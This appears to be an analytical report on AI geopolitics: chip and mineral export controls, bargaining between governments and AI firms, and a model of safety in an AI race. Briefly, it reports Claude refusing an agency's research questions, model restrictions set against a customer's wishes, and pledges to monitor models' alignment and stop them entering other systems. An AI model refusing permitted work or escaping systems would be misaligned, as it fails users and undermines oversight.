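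Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and each government then suspended its newest measures for a year. China has since extended its pause on the newer rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). After the remote-access rule came out, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later it also extended the pause on the gallium ban, but only until 27 January.

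Neither side has given up its leverage. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China's general licensing rules remain in force, as does its ban on sales to the American military. American officials have complained that China is not fully keeping its promises on minerals.

In another paper, *The Great Game* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger sketch how such threats might cancel out. If two great powers bargain as equals, the United States gains half the difference between what China would lose from a breakdown and what the United States would lose. Suppose China would lose 10 and the United States 6. The United States then gets concessions worth (10 − 6) ÷ 2 = 2. If China finds a threat that raises the American loss to 10, the United States gets nothing. Once they reach a deal, neither carries out its threat.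 The truce of 2025 looks much like this, but it also covered tariffs and soybeans, so it can't show how large a concession on rare earths a chip control can win.

The two weapons also work at different speeds. Akimitsu points out that gallium is a tiny part of a chip's cost. If it were 0.1%, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip only 0.9% more expensive. But a factory with no gallium can't make chips that need it. The simpler version of Clayton and colleagues' measure would not capture this, because it gives little weight to inputs that buyers spend little on.

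A Chinese mineral embargo can stop production as soon as stocks run out, while a US chip embargo only slows the growth of China's compute, because its existing chips keep running. Over time the advantage shifts to the United States, because other countries could build gallium refineries more easily than China could build a complete leading-edge chip industry. China's leverage is probably strongest in a crisis that lasts for months.

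### Why contain a customer?

When Nvidia sells chips to China, it earns money, but it also helps Chinese developers make AI that competes with American AI in other countries. *The Great Game* models this tradeoff. In the model, each great power can limit sales of an input, such as chips, to the other. Each then sells a finished product, such as AI, to third countries and threatens to withhold it from those that refuse its demands.

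A simplified example shows why the result depends on how similar the two products are. Suppose having both American and Chinese AI is worth 10 to a third country, and having either alone is worth 9. Washington can demand at most 1, because the country would lose only that much by refusing. Now suppose the United States restricts chip sales, which makes Chinese AI worse, so that it is worth only 5 on its own.

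| | Before the chip controls | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of having both | 10 | 9.5 |
| Value of American AI alone | 9 | 9 |
| Value of Chinese AI alone | 9 | 5 |
| Most the United States can demand | 10 − 9 = 1 | 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 |
| Most China can demand | 10 − 9 = 1 | 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 |
| What the country keeps | 8 | 4.5 |

American power over the country has more than quadrupled, although American AI is no better than before. If Washington values that gain more than the lost chip sales, it will choose containment and press third countries to stop buying from China.

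Suppose instead that American and Chinese AI do unrelated jobs, each worth 5. The United States can demand 5 whatever happens to Chinese AI, so it would gain nothing by weakening Chinese AI and would lose chip sales. The model therefore predicts that the great powers will accommodate each other and trade.

Chinese and American AI models are close substitutes for many uses, as the large Chinese share on OpenRouter suggests, so the paper's model predicts containment. Washington did something similar when it urged European governments to stop using Huawei's 5G equipment. But the same behaviour would make sense if American officials cared only about keeping their chips out of the Chinese army. The paper also treats each government as a single actor, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the remote-access rule that the Commerce Department issued.

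Third countries benefit from having a second supplier and lose when controls weaken that supplier. The model also implies that they could do badly if the great powers cooperated, because Washington and Beijing could then act like a single supplier and stop competing for these countries' business.

### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

A country that expects threats has a reason to build its own supply, even if foreign products are cheaper and better. Clayton and colleagues used language models to read company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to the American chip controls by increasing their research and development. This supports the view that the controls made China's drive for self-sufficiency more urgent.

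China also relies less on foreign chips than it did. With e at 3, losing all of them would have multiplied its costs by at least 3.2 when Nvidia held 90% of the Chinese market. In 2025, when domestic chips held nearly 41%, the loss would have multiplied costs by about 1.6. This comparison exaggerates China's progress, because domestic chips are less capable and owe part of their market share to the export controls. So far, the controls have increased China's effort to make advanced chips more than its output of them.

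Export controls have also used up some American leverage. A government that already withholds a product can't threaten to withhold it, and can only offer to sell it again. This is the best argument for selling China chips like the H200, since Chinese companies that depend on American chips have something to lose. But Chinese buyers placed few H200 orders, which suggests that Beijing understands the danger of depending on them.

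Clayton and colleagues think a dominant power can gain by credibly limiting its own use of threats, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. Washington's frequent reversals make such a promise hard to believe. A government that expects AI to transform warfare within a few years may not care about those alternatives, since Chinese factories that open in the 2030s would come too late to matter. If progress takes decades, the alternatives could outlast the advantage gained from the controls.

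### The countries that hold the chokepoints

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have few frontier models, but nobody can make the best AI chips without them. The table applies the basic formula, with e set to 3, to world market shares.

| Country | Input | Share | Cost multiple if withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | about 78% | 2.1 |
| United States | AI accelerators (Nvidia alone) | about 86% | 2.7 |
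| China | Refined magnet rare earths | 91% | 3.3 |
| Taiwan | Most advanced processors | 92% | 3.5 |
| China | Gallium | 99% | 10 |
| Netherlands | Leading-edge lithography machines | 100% | no limit |

Using one elasticity for everything is crude and probably understates Taiwan's leverage, because customers can't easily move a chip design to another factory. Even so, on these numbers the Netherlands and Taiwan have more leverage than the United States does through Nvidia.

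The United States has used these chokepoints more than the countries that hold them, for example to restrict China's access to ASML and TSMC. Clayton and colleagues allow for this by also measuring the power of an "American coalition" of the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan. They compare this to the way SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, can make an American financial threat far more powerful by joining it. The United States also claims legal authority over many foreign products that contain American technology, which helps it use the chokepoints.

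Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory use their leverage against the United States. But Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea and the Netherlands are American treaty allies. TSMC and the South Korean memory makers would also lose some of their best customers. Hirschman's point about unequal dependence applies here. A Dutch embargo would badly damage American AI, but the United States could retaliate in trade, finance and defence at once.

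The countries that supply machines, chips and memory can therefore use their leverage more effectively to resist demands than to make them. They could also use it to get something specific, such as a promise of continued access to American models in return for continued supplies. That promise would be easier to believe than one made to a country with nothing to withhold.

### When Washington withdrew a model

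The United States showed in June 2026 that it could cut foreigners off from a frontier model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Fable 5 was a new general-purpose model, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed for selected customers. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way to get around Fable's safeguards against hacking.

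The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included, instead of separating its customers by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

After the US order, some early testers, including the American company Cisco, kept access to the Mythos preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Two weeks later, Washington let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026).

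This was not coercion in Hirschman's sense, because Washington made no demand of any foreign government. The damage was also limited, since Anthropic's older models stayed available and the order didn't apply to other companies. But the speed of the cutoff worried foreign customers. A country that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones, but access to a model that runs in someone else's data centre can end the same day. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped Washington would not use this leverage. Cohere competes with Anthropic, so Gomez had a commercial reason to say this.

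Malaysia's experience is closer to the pressure the theory describes. The remote-access rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts chips for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Department also said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA reports that the week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use. Malaysia may have been trying to avoid American restrictions, which came anyway, or it may have wanted the information for its own planning.

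### What can middle powers do?

Malaysia and Canada are middle powers, states with wealth or influence but no leading AI firms. They have four main ways to reduce their dependence, and each protects against a different kind of loss.

A country can reduce what a foreign AI supplier can demand of it by building its own model. The model doesn't have to be the best in the world, as long as it can keep hospitals and tax offices running if the supplier withdraws. Some middle powers, such as South Korea, can already build such a model. But a model needs regular replacement to stay useful, and few countries can afford to keep training new ones. Most would also train them on American-designed chips, so they would still depend on the United States, though they would have much more warning before a cut-off began to harm them.

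Countries can make a serious alternative more affordable by forming a coalition and sharing the cost. In Clayton and colleagues' model of payment systems, each country protects itself by building its own small, inefficient system, and all of them end up worse off than if there had been no threats or defences. A shared system would waste less. The European Union is moving in this direction with its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to stop foreign states from deciding whether Europe has access to important AI, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026).

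But countries other than the United States and China received only about 18% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, and American companies own some of that share. A coalition would also have to decide which member hosts the data centres. Unless the others had a firm legal right to use them, that member would itself be able to cut off their access.

A government could support American export controls and foreign policy in return for a secure supply of chips and models. The AI Diffusion Rule came close to offering this to a top tier of 18 countries. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later, which shows that such a guarantee may be worth little after an election. The June order was worse for allies because it treated friendly and hostile foreigners alike.

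In *The Great Game*'s model, countries that can use only one great power's products have no alternative if they refuse its demands, so that power can take everything they gain from the relationship. But in practice, allies get military protection in return, and the Netherlands or South Korea could enforce a bargain by withholding supplies. A country without such supplies would give up its best bargaining tool if it stopped using Chinese technology to please Washington.

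A government can keep Chinese open-weight models ready as a backup. Once it has downloaded a model, nobody can take it back. The best Chinese models are months behind the American ones, but this matters little for translating documents or answering questions about benefits. This option is also by far the cheapest, since the Chinese developer has already paid for the training.

Chinese models are weaker substitutes for American ones in security work. Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models in the British and American hacking tests, and the EU's cybersecurity agency could not have replaced Mythos with it. Governments may also worry about hidden weaknesses in Chinese models, and Washington may press governments not to use them. China could also stop releasing its best models, leaving users with copies that would gradually become outdated.

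Solicitors Journal compares the June order with the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption. That attempt failed because people could get the software free almost anywhere. Frontier models are easier to control because companies keep them on their own computers and few customers have enough chips to run one. As open-weight models improve, companies' control over their own models becomes a weaker barrier, but customers' lack of chips remains one.

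A middle power can protect itself fairly cheaply against a sudden loss of American models by keeping an open-weight model tested and installed on computers it controls. It can keep using the American models in the meantime. Protecting itself against a long chip embargo is much harder, because an alternative source of chips would need its own designers, factories and memory suppliers. A coalition that included Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have the factories, machines and memory, but those three countries also have the most to lose from a dispute with the United States.

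## Who has the upper hand, a government or the AI firms it hosts?

In June 2026, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two of its models, and the order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. A country's large share of AI firms and chips gives its government power only if the government can direct those firms and the chips' owners. The American government has found it easier to stop companies from doing things than to make them do things. It has a great deal of influence over Nvidia but also depends heavily on the company's success.

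### What each side brings

A government's basic advantage is jurisdiction. Its courts can reach a company's executives, offices and bank accounts, so open defiance can lead to fines, seizures or prison. The US Commerce Department can also refuse an export licence, which a company can't get anywhere else. The armed forces and civilian agencies are large customers. In an emergency, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders ahead of private ones.

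Permits for land and electricity give an American president less leverage over AI firms, because cities, counties and state regulators issue many of them. A county that wants the tax revenue may still approve a data centre for a company that has offended the president.

The companies' main advantage is that they employ the few people who know how to train a frontier model, and those people can resign if a government takes over their employer. Companies also have the money to build data centres, can put the next one in another country, and fund election campaigns. The more a government uses a company's models, the more it would suffer if it lost access to them.

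### Does the bargain shift once the company has built?

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" for the way a foreign mining company's bargaining position weakens after it builds a mine. Before building, the company can choose between countries, and nobody is sure how much the ore is worth, so governments offer generous terms. Afterwards, the company can't move the mine, the government knows it is profitable, and local engineers have learned to run it. The government can then raise taxes or take the mine over, as Chile did with its American-owned copper mines in 1971.

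As with a mine, the owner of a data centre can't move the building, cooling plant or grid connection, so a government can add conditions once they are in place. But the chips can be moved by lorry, and they lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones come out. A government that seized a data centre would soon own outdated machines, and few companies would want to supply it with new ones. Companies therefore regain bargaining power with each generation of chips.

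Research on other industries supports this distinction. In 1987 the political scientist Stephen Kobrin studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. In mining, the host government's bargaining position improves over time, but Kobrin found no general tendency for this to happen in manufacturing. Where technology kept changing, companies could gain power.

An AI company can move its models and staff abroad more easily than its data centres. It can copy a model onto a few hard drives, and its engineers can change countries. But an American developer that left would still need American-designed chips, which the US government controls abroad as well as at home, and it would leave behind many of its investors and customers. A threat to leave is more credible against a host like Malaysia, which has data centres but neither the leading developers nor the companies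 that design their chips.

A government's bargaining position can also weaken as its employees get used to a model. They build their work around it, connect it to their databases and learn how it behaves, so it becomes harder to replace each year. Vernon saw the opposite in mining, where bargaining power shifted from the company to the government.

### One supplier or several?

How much a company can demand depends on what the government would do without it. Let V₁ be the value to the government of the best model, V₂ the value of the next best, and K the cost of switching. The government should accept any terms from the best supplier that cost it less than

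V₁ − V₂ + K.

Suppose the best model is worth 100 to a ministry, the next best is worth 90, and switching would cost 15. The ministry will accept restrictions that cost it up to 100 − 90 + 15 = 25. If there is no rival and it would have to go back to old software worth 30, it will accept restrictions that cost up to 100 − 30 + 15 = 85. A close rival therefore removes most of a supplier's power, even if the government never switches.

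An AI developer with billions of dollars in revenue can afford to lose one government contract, but probably not its export licences or all its customers in the defence industry. A government therefore gains power by linking its demand to something the company values much more than the contract.

Having several companies is useful to a government when it wants to buy something, but less so when it wants to prevent something, because it has to stop every company. If five developers can make a model that breaks into computer networks and one sells it abroad, restraint by the other four achieves little. With a single supplier, one government order covers the whole market. Chip controls are easier to apply because Nvidia's chips make up about two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

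But a government can't threaten to replace a company that has no close rival. Trump considered breaking up Nvidia to create more competition but dropped the idea after learning that new competitors would need years to catch up, according to Sims's *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*.

### A quarter of Nvidia's sales to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration was about to restrict sales of the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia designed for China. NPR reported that officials dropped the plan after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club and Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres (cited in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*). The administration halted the sales anyway later that month.

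Huang spent the next three months lobbying. In July he told Trump in the Oval Office that the United States was making a grave mistake by leaving China to its own chipmakers. Within days Nvidia said the administration was changing course, according to Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*.

The timing suggests lobbying worked, but the reversal was also part of a trade deal in which China agreed to cooperate on rare earths. Mint's *Nvidia’s Huang Wins China Reprieve in Rare Trade War Reversal* quotes the analyst Tobin Marcus, who said senior officials described the chip sales as something they had explicitly traded. China may therefore have done more than Huang to change the policy, though Huang's argument at least gave the administration a reason to see the concession as good for America.

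In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese buyers, and the administration negotiated a 25% share of the revenue. The government could ask for this because nobody else could give Nvidia permission. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $30 to make. Nvidia earns nothing on it without a licence and 100 − 30 − 25 = $45 with one, so it should pay, and it would accept any charge below $70.

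The administration had a reason to ask for less than the maximum, because it also wanted the sales to happen so that China would keep depending on American chips. A higher charge might have led Nvidia to raise its prices and pushed buyers towards Huawei.

Washington got its 25% share of Nvidia's revenue from licensed H200 sales to China, but those sales have been disappointing so far, and neither Washington nor Nvidia could make Chinese companies buy. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary, reports that regulators approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to companies including Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese buyers placed few orders for the H200, though, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China.

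### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was the first advanced AI company to supply models for classified government work. Its Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued about these limits by email with Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael. A court released the emails, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from them that the two sides were fighting over restrictions on Claude's use rather than access to it.

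On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Claude, and in early March he declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The government typically uses such designations against companies from hostile countries, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Trump banned Claude from the whole federal government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. The company said the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which is far more than the contract was worth.

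The courts then removed much of that threat. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one of the two designations and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

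The second case depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needed only a reasonable fear. Officials cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a possible military operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms of use. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

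The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't cover the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

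The Pentagon said in October that it had stopped using Claude, more than a month after its own deadline. Palantir had built Claude into Maven, the department's main system for organising intelligence, and analysts used it during the war with Iran to help identify possible targets. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET and former defence official, took the delay as proof that such models are "not just plug and play". Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had replaced Claude without disrupting operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar was defending his own product, but both accounts could be true, since the switch took about seven months and may still have gone smoothly.

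In the formula's terms, V₂ was close to V₁, and K was large but bearable. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because several other American companies sold similar models. If Anthropic had been as dominant in models as Nvidia is in chips, the Pentagon might have had to accept Anthropic's limits or use emergency powers.

The Pentagon seems to have found suppliers that are easier to work with, but the replacement contracts don't seem to give it everything it demanded. OpenAI says its contracts with the department forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI may differ from Anthropic over who decides whether a particular use is acceptable. OpenAI says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make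 them alone", whereas the appeals court stressed that Anthropic builds its restrictions into Claude.

The dispute also helps explain why Anthropic obeyed the June export order and resisted the Pentagon. The Commerce Department had, or at least claimed, legal authority to forbid a sale, and Anthropic risked penalties if it ignored the order. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to agree to new contract terms, which a company can refuse.

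### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the administration's new name for AI. Each company promised four things, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026):

- controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use
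- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of its board to see that problems get fixed.

The accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

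Two of the most important AI companies wanted more regulation than they got. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had pushed for government guardrails, while Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation". Trump wasn't trying to impose tougher rules, so we can learn little from the accord about whether Washington could.

On 3 December officials and companies set deadlines. By the end of 2026 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will stop its models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but a company could meet all of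 them and still hire an undemanding auditor.

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Early access gives officials information they need to judge whether a company's controls work, which they can't get from a promise of self-regulation.

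Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to set common standards, which could raise those of the least careful company. It could also make it harder for the government to play the companies against each other, if they all insisted on the same limits in their contracts.

### How Nvidia's chief executive got his job back

The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026) reports that Huang resigned from Nvidia, while the Fortune commentary says the board fired him unanimously.

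Then Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and Vice President JD Vance urged board members over a weekend to reinstate him. The board did so on Monday 23 November. It said in a statement that it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

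Trump evidently had a large influence on who runs Nvidia, without using a licence, a contract or a law. The board changed its mind within days and cited the government's assurance as a reason. But Trump likes to take credit, and the board may have had reasons of its own. Employees and investors had signed a petition for Huang, and Nvidia's shares had fallen to about $126, 47% below their record high of the month before.

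But Trump also admitted that the previous week's fall in the stock market had "probably" affected his thinking. The week had been one of the market's worst since the 2008 financial crisis. When Huang returned, Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% in a day, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 4.7%. A government that worries this much about a company's share price will find it hard to punish the company. Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, described Nvidia as "too big to fail".

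Even with the president's support, Nvidia can face serious trouble from Congress, prosecutors and regulators. Three House committees still planned to question Huang about national security. On the day he returned, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company where the businesswoman had been an executive. The Justice Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had broken export controls.

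### How China controls its AI companies

Chinese officials sum up their approach in a slogan, which *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) translates as "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The state plans power stations, data centres, chip production and university places, and invites companies to compete. Provinces and cities compete to attract them. Yu calls this "managed pluralism".

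Much of the state's control comes from deciding what companies can get. Officials favour domestic chips through purchasing rules, tax breaks and informal guidance to state-linked clouds and data centres. A developer that rents its compute from one of these clouds has to adapt to the state's choice of chips, even if nobody orders it to.

The Chinese government can influence a company without owning much of it. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and got one of its three board seats. Chinese law also requires companies to let Communist Party members set up a Party organisation at work. So the 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company that WireScreen traced to government bodies doesn't fully measure the state's influence.

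Chinese officials can also stop deals and restrict travel. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised them in a speech. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Such advice makes it harder for researchers to take their knowledge abroad, which weakens one of the companies' strongest sources of bargaining power.

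This kind of control has drawbacks. Founders and investors will risk less if officials can cancel the sale or listing that would have made them rich. Researchers who can't travel freely learn less from colleagues abroad. The clearest example is DeepSeek's attempt, with official encouragement, to train its next model on Huawei's chips, which the Financial Times reported in August 2025. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips, and the model was late.

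China's overall loss of innovation is much harder to estimate. Private investment in Chinese AI is a small fraction of the American figure, but a weak economy and American restrictions on investment also reduce it. Chinese models trail American ones partly because their developers have fewer chips. Moonshot and DeepSeek have still produced some of the world's best open-weight models under this system, perhaps because Beijing has let many companies compete. China might lose much more innovation if the state backed only one company.

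Some American practices have come to look more like Chinese ones because they steer a company without a general law, such as taking a quarter of its revenue from licensed chip sales to China or pressing its board to rehire its chief executive. Anthropic's case points to the biggest remaining difference. Anthropic sued the government, won an important part of the dispute, and kept selling Claude to other customers, which a Chinese company that refused the army would have little hope of doing.

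### When foreign governments press firms

Foreign governments press AI companies too. If Washington wants to keep advanced lithography machines out of China, it can threaten ASML directly or threaten the Dutch government so that it restrains ASML. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) works out whether a great power gains more by threatening the company or its government.

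Their model has a small country with two industries. One can use only the great power's product. The other also uses a rival's product, which becomes more valuable as more local companies adopt it. Suppose, for illustration, that the country's banks earn 9 from American AI, which they can't replace. Its software companies earn 5 from American AI and also use Chinese AI. Chinese AI earns them 10 if they all use it fully, but only 4 if the others cut back, because there would be fewer local engineers and compatible products. Washington regards the use of Chinese AI as a harm of 20 and wants to end it.

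If Washington threatens each company separately, the banks will pay up to 9 to keep American AI. A software company that expects the others to comply values Chinese AI at only 4 and American AI at 5, so it will give up Chinese AI and pay 1 to keep American AI. Washington collects 10 in total and ends the use of Chinese AI in the country.

The country's government would be harder to exploit than its software companies, because it can see that they would do well if they all refused. Refusing would lose it 9 + 5 = 14 but let it keep Chinese AI, worth 10, so it will give up Chinese AI but pay only 4 on top of that. Washington gets more by pressing the companies, because each one ignores the harm its compliance does to the others.

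The result changes if American AI earns the software companies only 2. None of them will give up Chinese AI, which earns them 4, for that, so Washington can make them cut their use of Chinese AI by at most half. Pressing the government works better, because it also cares about the banks.

| | American AI earns software companies 5 | American AI earns software companies 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing companies | 9 + 1 = 10 | 9 − half of 20 = −1 |
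| Pressing the government | 14 − 10 = 4 | 11 − 10 = 1 |

The figures are Washington's gains minus the harm from any Chinese AI still in use. A foreign power should press companies when it has strong leverage over the ones whose behaviour it wants to change. It should press the host government when its leverage is mainly over other companies, because the government can force one industry to make concessions to protect another.

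Clayton and colleagues assume that a government does nothing in advance to protect its companies, and acknowledge that the assumption matters. For example, a government could forbid its companies to comply with another country's demands. The European Union tried this in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in America.

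Concentration weakens the case for pressing companies. The model assumes companies so small that each treats the market as fixed, whereas a giant like ASML knows its own decisions will change it. A foreign power also can't play a company off against rivals if the company has none. Pressing companies is more likely to have an advantage with the many businesses that use AI, or with the data centre operators that compete to rent out chips.

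A dominant company may still be worth pressuring if its own government listens to it. Nvidia wanted Chinese customers, so China could offer or withhold access to its market, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for selling there in the Oval Office. When Nvidia announced its return to China in July 2025, Huang was in Beijing for a government-sponsored event. This doesn't prove that Beijing directed his lobbying, since Nvidia had its own reasons to want the sales. But a foreign government that buys from the only major supplier of a product can gain an advocate with that supplier's government without threatening anyone.

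## Does a large lead make it easier to slow down?

A company that is well ahead of its rivals can pause to check that its AI is safe and still finish first. The American lead could make AI development safer in this way, but only if somebody can make the American companies slow down together, because each one's closest rival is usually another American company.

### A race among several teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses how careful to be, from s = 0 (no precautions) to s = 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

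A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the best team's lead over the second best. To win, the second team must choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, so it can expect at most s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The two are equal when

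s = Δ/e.

With enmity (e) at 1, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would accept the risk of disaster and overtake it. A lead of 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. Halving the enmity raises the safety level as much as doubling the lead does.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two teams tend to be closer in skill when there are more teams. In the model, µ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners on safety. The average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. The race is safer when µ is high, because skill then mostly decides who wins and teams gain little by cutting corners. When µ is close to 0, the teams take no precautions.

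What the teams know also matters. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas, with enmity at 1.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The race is safest when teams don't know whether they are ahead or behind, because they then have less reason to gamble. More teams make the race more dangerous, with one exception. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

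In this model, publishing AI systems' test scores could make a race more dangerous by revealing companies' capabilities. The result doesn't cover outside evaluators' checks on a company's precautions, because teams in the model can already predict how careful the others will be.

### Several teams under one government

Armstrong and colleagues treat every team as independent, with no authority above it, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division all answer to the American government.

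Suppose that three American teams have capabilities of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, that the best Chinese team has 1.4, and that enmity is 1. Without regulation, the leader is only 0.1 ahead of the next team, so the chance of disaster is 90%. If American law holds all three American teams to the same safety level, the leader has to worry only about the Chinese team, which it leads by 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

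If those three teams were in three different countries, no single government could do this. When the leading firms are in one country, its government can therefore use a lead that no company could use alone. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but a common safety rule would have a similar effect and let the companies keep competing.

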